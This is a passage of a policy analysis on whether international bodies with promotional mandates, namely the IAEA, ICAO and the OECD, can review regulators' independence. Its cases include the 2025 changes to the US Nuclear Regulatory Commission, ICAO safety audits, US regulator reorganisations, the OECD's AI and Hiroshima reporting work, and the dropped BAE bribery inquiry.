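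It is hard to say how much the IAEA contributed, because the first bill came before the review and a government that invites private investors has its own reasons to give the regulator a stronger legal basis. Both sides could cite the review. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, the government said the mission had acknowledged the regulator's "functional independence", and then reported the recommendation to put that independence into law. The favourable remark about practice rested largely on interviews with officials who had strong reasons to make it, and ministers could quote it for as long as the law stayed the same.

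### How states review one another under the Convention

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a useful comparison because governments conduct the review themselves. The IAEA organises the meetings as secretariat but does not write the findings. If the parties handle independence as gently as IRRS teams sometimes do, the IAEA's promotional mandate cannot be the only reason. The comparison is imperfect because many of these governments also promote nuclear power. By the parties' count, 37 of the 98 have nuclear plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut.

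The latest review followed this timetable:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Each party submits a national report | By 1 September 2025 |
| Other parties send written questions and comments | By 15 December 2025 |
| The party sends its answers | By 16 March 2026 |
| Country groups discuss the reports in Vienna | First week of the meeting of 13 to 24 April 2026 |
| The full meeting discusses common issues and adopts a summary report | Second week |

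The organisers divided the parties into seven country groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. Most parties gave a presentation to their group and took further questions. The group then agreed a country review report by consensus. Because the country under review belongs to the group, it presumably has considerable influence over the wording.

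Groups can identify a "good practice", an "area of good performance", a "challenge" or a "suggestion". In April 2026 they recorded 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, compared with 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. None of the four categories corresponds to an IRRS recommendation. A challenge may be just a difficult task that the country has already begun.

The parties received 5,481 written questions. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Only three parties failed to respond to their questions, including Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant.

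Countries building their first nuclear plants deserve close attention because they are setting up a regulator while the government is committed to finishing a reactor. Egypt and Türkiye are also in this position, and both answered their written questions. Bangladesh's case shows that a government can take part in the review and avoid the written questioning, but it doesn't show why Bangladesh did so. The delay may have been due more to a shortage of staff than to anything it wanted to hide.

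### The changes to the American regulator

The parties to this review had an obvious reason to ask about independence in the United States. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate nuclear power without promoting it, and the NRC has been a model for regulators elsewhere. In May 2025, President Trump ordered changes to it.

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". It directs that the regulator's "mission shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also sets a national goal of increasing nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

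The word "facilitating" does not by itself turn the NRC into a promoter. Any body that grants licences makes an activity possible, and a slow decision is not necessarily a safe one. Congress had already moved in this direction with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC then rewrote its mission statement, and its mission is now to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The order relies on that act and lists the country's reputation for nuclear safety among the things to maintain.

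The order's detailed instructions are harder to reconcile with the rule of separation:

- When it licenses reactors, the NRC must consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety.
- It must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months, and on continued operation of an existing one within a year.
- It must revise all its regulations, working with the White House budget office and with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting programme. The order gave it until November 2026 to finish.
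- It must cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors may grow, and reduce its independent committee of safety advisers to the legal minimum.
- If the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely, the NRC must look only at new risks that arise from its commercial use.

The last instruction bears most directly on Article 8(2) of the Convention, because the Department of Energy promotes nuclear energy. If the NRC may not re-examine risks that the department has considered, a promoter makes part of the safety judgement for those designs. The instruction could be defended on the grounds that repeating a competent test wastes time and that the NRC still decides whether to grant the licence. That defence would be persuasive if the department's tests were as demanding and as open to challenge as the NRC's own reviews.

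The requirement to weigh economic benefits makes capture harder to identify, as any dual mandate does. But the order also requires agencies to carry it out consistently with existing law, so its practical effect depends on how far the commissioners think the law allows them to go.

A few weeks later, in June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said the president had given no cause. The remaining commissioners may now expect to lose their posts if they resist the White House, even if nobody threatens them.

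Three former chairs of the NRC have warned that its independence is in danger. The NRC's present chairman disagrees, as does Adam Stein, a nuclear policy analyst at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours nuclear power. The present chairman knows the agency's work from the inside, but the president decides who holds the post. The former chairs don't face that pressure, though they may be inclined to defend the agency as they ran it.

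A small piece of evidence predates the order. In January 2025 the NRC's staff asked to suspend parts of their yearly assessment of the reactor inspection programme for 2024 and 2025, because the ADVANCE Act required immediate work. The commissioners agreed in April. The new duties competed with a check on safety, which resembles the problem of competing tasks that Holmström and Milgrom describe, but this does not show that inspections became worse.

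### What the United States told the other parties

Other governments received an account of these events in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. American officials completed the report in August 2025, about three months after Executive Order 14300 and two months after Hanson's dismissal.

The chapter on Article 8 describes the regulator's independence mainly as the law defines it. The president appoints the five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to staggered five-year terms. The chapter states twice that commissioners "may only be removed" for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but does not mention that the president had just removed one. The statement is correct about the statute but misleading about how secure the commissioners were in August 2025.

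The chapter discusses an earlier order more openly. Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, ended the NRC's exemption from White House review of its planned regulations and required the heads of independent agencies to consult the president's office regularly on policies and priorities. The NRC reported both changes and said it was still evaluating the order. The chapter's discussion of independence does not mention Executive Order 14300, although that order concerned only the NRC and went much further.

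Other parties therefore had a clear reason to ask questions. They also had time, since Executive Order 14300 was issued nearly seven months before the deadline for written questions.

Earlier reviews of the United States had been mild. In 2023 its country group praised it for "adapting risk tolerance" and for its new approaches to transforming the agency. The group also identified six challenges. Five were to continue or sustain something the United States was already doing, such as preparing to license advanced reactors. The sixth was to decide on the scope and timing of an IRRS mission.

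The NRC supports more than ten IAEA review missions a year, but it last hosted a full IRRS mission in 2010. The review team made two recommendations and 20 suggestions and identified 25 good practices. By the end of the follow-up in 2014, the reviewers had closed one recommendation and 19 suggestions. The country group requested a new mission, and the one-sentence response in section 2.4.2 of the national report is that the NRC is "currently evaluating" whether to host one, with no date given.

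### The April 2026 meeting

The meeting's summary report lists five major common issues: staffing and knowledge transfer, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear safety work, emergency preparedness, and supply chains. Independence appears only in the discussion of staffing, where the Contracting Parties say stable funding is essential to keep skilled people and "to ensure regulatory independence".

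The remark about funding is sensible, but stable funding does not protect a commissioner whom the president can dismiss, or a regulator ordered to rewrite its rules with White House staff.

A party could have raised the American changes, and even questioned the United States closely about Hanson, without the summary recording it. The summary does not reproduce the 5,481 questions, the country review reports or the individual challenges, and it rarely names a country except to record attendance and paperwork. It shows only that the parties did not make independence a common issue, which is unsurprising if they thought of it as a problem in one or two countries.

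The tone of the meeting may have discouraged such questions. Its president, Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan, asked for a "highly technical, constructive and non-political environment". Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, also urged the parties to keep to technical matters. Both seem to have been thinking mainly of armed conflict, especially around the Zaporizhzhya plant in Ukraine. But a regulator's independence from its government is a political subject, and a delegate who wanted to avoid it could have cited their advice.

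If the parties did stay quiet, the IAEA's promotional mandate would explain little of their silence, because governments asked the questions and agreed on the reports. Governments have their own reasons for restraint. Some want American reactors or American help with their regulators, and all know that they will be reviewed in the same week.

The next American report should show part of what happened, since the current one listed the challenges from 2023. The parties meet again in April 2029. An IRRS mission could come sooner and would test the IAEA more directly, because the mission team would have to compare the NRC with Requirement 4 and grade any shortfall. But if the mission covered only operating reactors, as the 2010 mission did, it could leave out the licensing of new reactors, where the pressure on the NRC is greatest.

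## Evidence from aviation and from agencies that lost their promotional duties

The closest parallel to the IAEA is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that has a duty to develop air transport and also audits national aviation safety authorities. Its audits are more demanding in form than IRRS missions, which suggests that a promotional mandate does not by itself explain why IAEA reviews depend so heavily on the host. Further evidence comes from the United States, where the government has reorganised three safety regulators to separate regulation from promotion or other conflicting work.

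Article 44 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, requires ICAO to "foster the planning and development of international air transport" and lists nine aims. The first is the "safe and orderly growth" of civil aviation, and another is to promote the safety of flight. Safety is therefore one of ICAO's objectives, whereas the IAEA's Statute mentions it only among the Agency's powers. But the duty to promote is just as clear, and ICAO still lists the economic development of air transport among its strategic goals.

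### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. Its auditors assess how well a government oversees aviation and do not inspect airlines.

The Chicago Convention does not mention audits, but a state can hardly avoid one. Each state signs a memorandum of understanding with ICAO, which decides every year whom to audit based on earlier results, the amount of aviation in the country and progress in fixing known problems. States postponed ten activities from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. ICAO can respond with a mandatory request for information, and a state that doesn't answer properly risks an adverse finding. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, although it examined Afghanistan and Iraq only through documents.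 Its auditors spent two weeks on the United States in July 2024. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, last hosted a full IRRS mission in 2010.

The auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions, each based on the Convention, ICAO's standards or its guidance. The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. A newer edition, for audits from July 2025, adds questions on how a state manages safety risks as a whole.

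If ICAO's auditors cannot obtain enough evidence that a state complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding, so the burden of proof is on the state. The IRRS team in India in 2015 reported that it had not noticed any compromised decisions, which counted in the regulator's favour. Under ICAO's rule, the team would have had to issue a finding unless it had enough evidence that the regulator's decisions were not compromised.

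The state then draws up a plan to correct the problems. ICAO checks the results by sending another team or, for matters such as new legislation, by reading documents in Montreal.

| | IRRS mission | ICAO audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it takes place | The host government | ICAO |
| Basis for findings | The team compares the regulator with IAEA standards | Auditors answer standard protocol questions |
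| Overall score | None | Percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily |
| Publication | The government decides | Scores are public, and other member states can read the reports |

By 2008 every ICAO member state had agreed to publish its safety audit results, but each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Today anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, but only governments and other authorised users can read the findings behind the scores.

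ICAO issues a notice of a significant safety concern for the most urgent problems, where a state has let an airline, airport or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements, putting international aviation at immediate risk. ICAO gives all member states the full technical details so that they can protect themselves.

Other governments also make their own judgements of a country's aviation safety. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Oversight* page reports that the United States downgraded the safety rating of a group of Eastern Caribbean states, and that the European Union removed Gabon's airlines from its blacklist. If ICAO were too lenient about a country, such decisions could expose the mistake. No comparable body competes with the IAEA in reviewing nuclear regulators.

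ICAO shares some of the IAEA's weaknesses. It relies on experts lent by national authorities, who may be reluctant to criticise colleagues, though fixed questions give them less room to soften their findings. It also reports that 94 per cent of the audited states that gave feedback were satisfied. That may reflect the auditors' professional conduct, but a reviewer that treats satisfaction as a measure of success has some reason to please the states it audits.

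### What the scores measure

The protocol questions cover eight critical elements of a state's oversight system. The table gives the average score on each element for the 159 states that ICAO has assessed under its current approach.

| Critical element | 2014, % | 2024, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Authorities and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
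| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

ICAO says the first five elements concern what a state has established, and the last three concern how the state uses it. Scores for the first five rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points in ten years, while scores for the last three rose by only 3.7. Governments evidently find it easier to pass laws and train staff than to make airlines fix the problems inspectors find. A reviewer that looked mainly at the law would have missed the slower progress on the last three elements.

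The scores don't suggest that ICAO avoids giving bad news. Among states audited more than once, the score rose in 50 cases and fell in 39, and the average fall was about 15 points. An organisation that wanted to flatter its members would probably not publish so many declines. But these figures cannot show whether scores are too high in general, because nobody knows what the correct scores would be.

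They also provide little evidence about capture, because independence from industry is not one of the eight elements. The third element comes closest. It calls for adequately funded authorities with defined functions, and for guidance to staff on avoiding conflicts of interest. An authority could meet all of these requirements and still give in whenever the national airline objected to a decision.

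Even a question that does concern independence has little effect on the overall score. If 700 questions apply to a state and 490 answers are satisfactory, the score is 70 per cent. One more unsatisfactory answer lowers it by about 0.14 percentage points, whether the problem is a missing checklist or an inspector who cannot act without the airline's approval. ICAO calculates a separate score for priority questions, which helps, but a reader who sees only the overall score could easily mistake a captured regulator for a good one.

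ICAO is more direct about separation in two areas. It says that overseeing air traffic controllers is harder when the regulator and the control service have the same management. It also reports that only 44 per cent of states have an independent authority for investigating accidents, and warns that investigations without one may lose objectivity and credibility. So a body with a promotional mandate can say publicly that most of its members lack an important kind of independence. However, the figure is global, so it doesn't embarrass any particular government, and it concerns investigators rather than regulators.

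Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts such as deaths that are often zero but occasionally very high. They too found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, as well as associations with national income and population. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO has also said that its audit scores correlate with accident rates.

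These results are encouraging but cannot show that audits prevent accidents. A state that complies well may also have newer aircraft, better airports and more experienced pilots. There have been fewer fatal accidents than ICAO projected from the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999. But the projection assumes that the rate would never have fallen below that low without the audits, and ICAO itself attributes part of the improvement to better technology and other safety measures.

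A correlation between audit scores and accidents would not rule out leniency either. If ICAO gave every state ten points too many, the correlation would be the same. The studies are better evidence that compliance is related to safety than that the auditors are strict enough.

### The Atomic Energy Commission after 1974

The first of the three American reorganisations is the clearest case of separating promotion from regulation. By the early 1970s, critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for nuclear power had weakened its safety rules, particularly on the emergency cooling of reactors. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 dissolved the commission, giving regulation to the new NRC and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but during the oil crisis President Nixon also hoped that a separate regulator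 would license plants faster.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept many of the Atomic Energy Commission's people. Four of its first five commissioners had experience at the older agency, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. This is good evidence that changing the law does not immediately change how officials think.

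Complaints continued long after those officials had retired. In 2002 the NRC's inspector general found that its staff had let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. After the delay, workers discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power by then, but its staff still gave weight to the owner's finances.

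Presidents could also influence the agency through appointments. Jimmy Carter replaced its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, after Three Mile Island. In 1981, Ronald Reagan returned Hendrie to the post, which observers saw as a reaction to slow licensing.

More recently, political leaders have moved the NRC back towards its predecessor's role. Besides the ADVANCE Act and President Trump's order, Geiger describes the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said the agency "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment".

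Industry experience does not prove capture. Nieh also worked for the NRC for more than 20 years, and Geiger points out that nobody has established a link between commissioners' backgrounds and their performance. But the history shows that separation can weaken over time. Congress and the president can restore much of a promotional duty without merging the agencies again.

### The Federal Aviation Administration after 1996

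The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The transportation secretary assured the public that the airline was safe, but a month later the airline agreed with the FAA to stop flying. Critics blamed the dual mandate, and in October Congress removed promotion from the FAA's stated mission and made safety the highest priority.

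This was a much smaller change than the division of the Atomic Energy Commission. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. The law also kept some language about encouraging civil aeronautics. The FAA is therefore a fair test of whether rewording a mandate is enough, but it offers little evidence about the effects of full separation.

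Rewording the FAA's mandate does not seem to have been enough. In 2008 FAA inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections. More serious accusations followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. A House committee concluded in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

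A panel appointed after the crashes was less critical, calling the FAA's certification process "effective" while urging improvements, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA also had practical reasons to delegate certification work, since a manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft far better than the government does and the agency lacked the resources to duplicate all their work. It had delegated such work for decades before Congress changed its mission.

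The MAX case therefore shows that a regulator can face plausible allegations of capture even after it loses its promotional mission. The 1996 change may still have made a difference, but nobody can observe how the FAA would have behaved without it.

ICAO's auditors cover delegation by asking whether a state supervises those who carry out safety tasks on its behalf. But a regulator can have a documented process for supervising a manufacturer and still defer to that manufacturer on an important decision, and auditors are unlikely to detect this with a protocol question.

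### The offshore drilling agency after 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. More drilling brought in more money, which gave the agency a reason to favour expansion in addition to its duty to develop offshore energy. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of about 4.9 million barrels in 2010, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said that the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and must be divided. By late 2011 three separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

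According to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), a consultant had reported six years earlier that a device for preventing blowouts might not work in deep water, and MMS had required no changes. The inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies, and in some cases sex and drugs.

Dividing the agency did not end the criticism. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. In 2019, when the government relaxed drilling rules adopted after the spill, environmental groups accused it of favouring the industry again. The 2019 complaint is weaker evidence of capture, because an elected administration that openly wanted more drilling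 chose to relax the rules.

### Carrigan's doubts about separation

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan argues that reformers have been too quick to blame competing missions for regulatory disasters. He combines a statistical comparison of agencies, a case study of MMS and a theoretical model. According to the Cato Institute's review, he considers three failures: the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks before the financial crisis, and Japan's regulation of Fukushima.

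The statistical comparison uses ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office scored federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Agencies that combined regulation with other missions tended to score worse than agencies with a narrower role. This supports the usual criticism only up to a point, because the ratings measured the design, management and results of programmes, not whether a regulator favoured its industry. The "other missions" also include work that is not promotional, such as collecting revenue, and Congress may have given several missions to agencies whose work was already difficult.

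Carrigan doubts that mixed duties explain the failure of MMS, partly because the agency had already separated some of them internally. Its revenue programme operated mainly from an office near Denver, while most of its offshore staff worked in the Gulf region. The two programmes shared a director but did different work. The episode involving sex and drugs took place mainly in the Colorado revenue programme, so it does not show that revenue staff corrupted safety inspectors. Some inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, but that could have happened in an agency that only did inspections.

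This argument is persuasive about revenue and less so about promotion. The offshore programme itself handled both leasing and safety, so the people responsible for expanding drilling worked in the same organisation as those responsible for restraining it, and their distance from Denver did not separate them from each other. A director responsible for every programme could also have set priorities that affected all of them.

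His other explanation is political. For years, presidents and members of Congress had wanted more domestic oil, and MMS responded to them. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, similarly argues that in speeding up the Deepwater Horizon permit, the agency was doing "precisely what congressional representatives from the Gulf region were expecting". If so, a regulator with no other duties would have faced the same pressure. It might have resisted a little better, since its head could not have cited a leasing target, but politicians would still have controlled its budget.

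Carrigan also thinks that separating two tasks has drawbacks, because they may depend on the same information. Defenders of the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks argued that close contact with banks helped it set monetary policy and decide when to lend in a crisis. Opponents replied that several large banks had failed under its supervision. Carrigan concludes that it is sometimes better to keep competing missions together, depending on how much each task relies on information from the other and how badly they conflict.

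### How far this applies to an international reviewer

The American cases give reason not to expect too much from separation, but they are poor evidence of how much difference it makes. There are only three, and each change followed a scandal, an accident or years of public criticism. An agency may then improve because it is being watched closely, or appear not to improve because critics look harder for faults. Nobody has compared these regulators with similar ones that kept their promotional duties over the same period.

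The NRC, the FAA and MMS could also approve or stop activities worth large sums, so companies had much to gain from influencing them. An IAEA team can only criticise another regulator, and the companies affected are unlikely to know its members, so direct pressure from industry should be weaker. However, an accident sometimes shows the public that a licensing decision was wrong, and the public has no such check on a verdict that a regulator is independent.

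The political explanation applies better to the IAEA. The governments that own, sell or want reactors also fund the IAEA and sit on its board. If they set up a separate organisation to review nuclear regulators, many of the same governments would fund and govern it. Such a body would have no duty to promote nuclear power, and its staff would not share a Director General with people who promote it. But if governments are the main source of leniency, it could be almost as lenient as the IAEA.

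ICAO is a better guide because it is an international reviewer that has kept its promotional mandate. Its experience suggests that states can accept standard questions, public scores and unrequested audits without first amending a founding treaty. The IAEA could adopt some of these methods, but ICAO's scores would need better questions about independence to help much in detecting regulatory capture.

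The IAEA would find it harder to reproduce the incentive that leads governments to tolerate ICAO's audits. An airline needs other countries' permission to land, so its government has a strong interest in showing those countries that it oversees the airline well. A power reactor stays in one country, and a government that refuses a review can keep it running.

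## The OECD as a reviewer of AI regulators and institutes

The OECD has no mandate today to review whether a country's AI regulator or AI institute is independent of industry. It is a plausible candidate because it has reviewed its members' policies for decades and already sets principles for AI. It also has a duty to promote economic growth and a programme to promote the adoption of AI, so the objection to the IAEA would apply to it too. But its record does not fully support the objection, because one OECD body, the Working Group on Bribery, has publicly criticised a powerful member for letting commercial arguments reach its prosecutors.

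### What the OECD promotes

Article 1 of the OECD's founding treaty (*Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, 1960) commits the organisation to policies that achieve the "highest sustainable economic growth and employment", support economic expansion in developing countries and expand world trade. The treaty does not single out any technology, so its promotional mandate is looser than the IAEA's. If the OECD concluded that some use of AI was bad for employment, it could advise against that use and still be following its treaty.

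The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the text usually known as the AI Principles. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more broadly in May 2024. The five principles apply to everyone involved with AI and cover matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. There are also five recommendations to governments. The first is to invest in AI research, and another is to adapt their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment.

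The OECD's AI Recommendation addresses safety, and its 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. However, the preamble also describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread of AI. The OECD's clearest mandate to promote AI is in the final part, which instructs the Digital Policy Committee, the body that proposed the Recommendation, to foster dialogue "to promote trust in and adoption of AI".

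A defender could reasonably reply that the OECD wants people to adopt only trustworthy AI, and that weak oversight would make AI less trustworthy. But measures that make AI more trustworthy can also reduce public trust in it. A report that an AI institute was captured might eventually lead to better oversight, though it would first make the public more suspicious of AI.

The OECD's recent work treats faster AI adoption as a goal. Canada made AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms a priority of its G7 presidency in 2025, and asked the OECD's staff for a discussion paper. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* describes the difference in adoption between small and large firms as a persistent gap, and sorts small firms into types so that governments can target their support. The G7's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* then used the OECD's figures, which show adoption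 in Canada doubling from 6.1 to 12.2 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The OECD has continued this work with a survey, reported in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), which found that small firms were adopting AI rapidly, mostly through off-the-shelf products.

A review that made the public or ministers nervous about AI could slow the adoption that the OECD has worked to speed up, although helping a bakery use a chatbot is very different from protecting the developer of an advanced model from scrutiny.

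### Money and the role of companies

Under Article 20 of the Convention, member governments share the OECD's general expenses according to a scale set by its Council, on which every member sits. The Council can finance other work however it chooses, including through contributions from governments with a particular interest in a subject. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025), for example, reports that France announced a voluntary contribution to the bribery group's work in March 2025. Neither the Convention nor the AI Recommendation fixes how much of the AI work may depend on such money or whether companies may provide it. A government considering the OECD as a reviewer should therefore ask for a breakdown of the AI work's funding. Article 11 provides some protection by forbidding the staff to take instructions from any government or outside authority.

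Companies have influenced the AI work mainly by supplying expertise. The group that helped prepare the Recommendation in 2018 and 2019 had more than 50 experts, from industry but also from government, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The OECD's current network of AI experts also includes people from business. It would be hard to write sensible principles for AI without people from business.

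Employers also have an official channel, the advisory committee Business at OECD. Its *Empowering SMEs* (2025) urged the OECD's committee on small firms to address "cumulative regulatory and administrative burdens". This is ordinary lobbying, not evidence of capture. Business at OECD also reports to the Working Group on Bribery, and that group has still been severe.

Companies have their largest role in the Hiroshima reporting framework. In 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* are based on the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Developers and other organisations answer the questions about themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports.

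Some of the organisations that might report also helped shape the questions. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes a trial in the summer of 2024 in which 20 organisations from ten countries, including developers of advanced AI, universities and auditing firms, tested a draft and gave feedback. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD stressed that listing an organisation did not mean endorsing or certifying it.

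That disclaimer is sensible, but the OECD was less cautious when it analysed the answers. Its announcement, carried in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), began with the claim that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence came from companies that volunteered to describe their own practices, and those with poor practices had good reason not to volunteer. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in May 2026 at an event organised by Tech7, an alliance of technology industry associations. The framework is useful for learning what companies say they do, but it gives little indication of how the OECD would act as a reviewer that had to check those statements.

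### Advice on independence

The OECD has more relevant experience with economic regulators, which oversee industries such as energy, telecommunications and water. For *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), it surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries about their independence in practice. More than half placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff could hold before or after working for the regulator. In its summary, the OECD warned that this opened the way to "revolving doors" and conflicts of interest with industry. This is pointed criticism from an organisation devoted to growth, but it does not embarrass any particular regulator.

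After the survey, the OECD published practical advice in *Creating a Culture of Independence*, which draws on the experience of more than 80 regulators and offers a checklist for resisting undue influence. Armiento (2019) lists its five dimensions: a clear role, transparency and accountability, financial independence, independent leadership and staff behaviour. The OECD expects pressure from politicians as well as companies. In an example from its brochure on the guidance, politicians may oppose an electricity price rise to win popularity, while the electricity company may push for a larger rise than its costs justify.

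This advice is more concrete than the IAEA's phrase "effectively independent". If the reviewers of Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007 had used such a checklist, they might have treated staff rotation through the energy ministry as a threat to independence. However, the OECD regards independence only as a means to efficient services. Few people would disagree, but a reviewer who took this view could excuse a regulator's dependence on a ministry if the services seemed to be running well.

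The OECD also reviews individual regulators, including Peru's telecommunications and water regulators, Portugal's energy regulator and Latvia's utilities regulator. According to the OECD's *Performance of regulators*, these reviews take place within its Network of Economic Regulators, whose members' experience helped shape the method. The reviewers examine whether a regulator has clear objectives and can measure its results. The OECD describes the method as a way to help regulators with the difficulty of measuring performance.

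These reviews therefore resemble management advice more than investigations of regulatory capture. The weight a review deserves depends on who asked for it, who paid for it and who sat on the team. A regulator that commissioned its own review would probably not ask whether it was too close to industry, and a ministry that commissioned one might not want to hear about its own interference.

### The dropped BAE inquiry

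The Working Group on Bribery is the strongest evidence that a promotional body can judge its members frankly. It monitors a separate treaty, the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires states to prosecute people and companies that bribe foreign officials to win business. The treaty has 46 parties, including all 38 OECD members, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. Article 5 forbids governments to let economic interests, relations with another state or the suspect's identity influence an investigation or prosecution.

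In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) dropped an investigation into alleged bribery by BAE Systems, a British arms company, over the Al Yamamah arms contract with Saudi Arabia. The government cited national security. Saudi officials had allegedly threatened to end intelligence cooperation. The Working Group, which had been criticising Britain's bribery laws for years, responded quickly.

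| Date | What the Working Group did |
|---|---|
| December 1999 | Urged Britain to pass a law specifically against foreign bribery |
| October 2002 | Recommended a comprehensive anti-corruption law, after a partial reform in 2001 |
| March 2005 | Repeated that Britain needed a modern foreign bribery law |
| January 2007 | Publicly expressed serious concern about the end of the BAE investigation |
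| March 2007 | Decided on an additional review, including a visit |
| April 2008 | Sent examiners to London for three days |
| October 2008 | Adopted a critical report |

The government left many of the examiners' 125 written questions unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah. But campaigners had challenged the decision in court, and the case led the government to release internal documents. The OECD's final report, *United Kingdom* (2008), uses these documents to trace how the decision came about.

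In December 2005 the Attorney General's office quoted Article 5 to ministers and told them to take it into account in their advice. Ministers replied that the article might not apply at such an early stage, and warned that the Saudis could take their business elsewhere, including an order for Typhoon fighter aircraft. A year later the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, acknowledged in a note to the Attorney General that Article 5 ruled out economic considerations. He also mentioned in the note the "critical difficulty" the case was causing for the Typhoon negotiations.

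Britain argued that only the SFO director's reasons mattered, and the director said that commercial factors had not affected his decision to drop the case. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in July 2008 that the decision was lawful. These are serious points in Britain's favour, but the examiners concluded that the government had done too little to keep economic arguments away from prosecutors or to look for alternatives to dropping the case. They noted that the court had applied domestic law and that its ruling did not remove their concerns under the Convention. They didn't find that Britain had breached the Convention and took no position on BAE's guilt.

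The Working Group also found that the SFO needed greater independence. Its review tested independence in practice much better than the IAEA's interviews in Japan and India did, because the examiners could compare what officials said with what ministers had written at the time. However, they had those documents only because of the court case. Without it, they would have had to rely heavily on a government that was not answering their questions.

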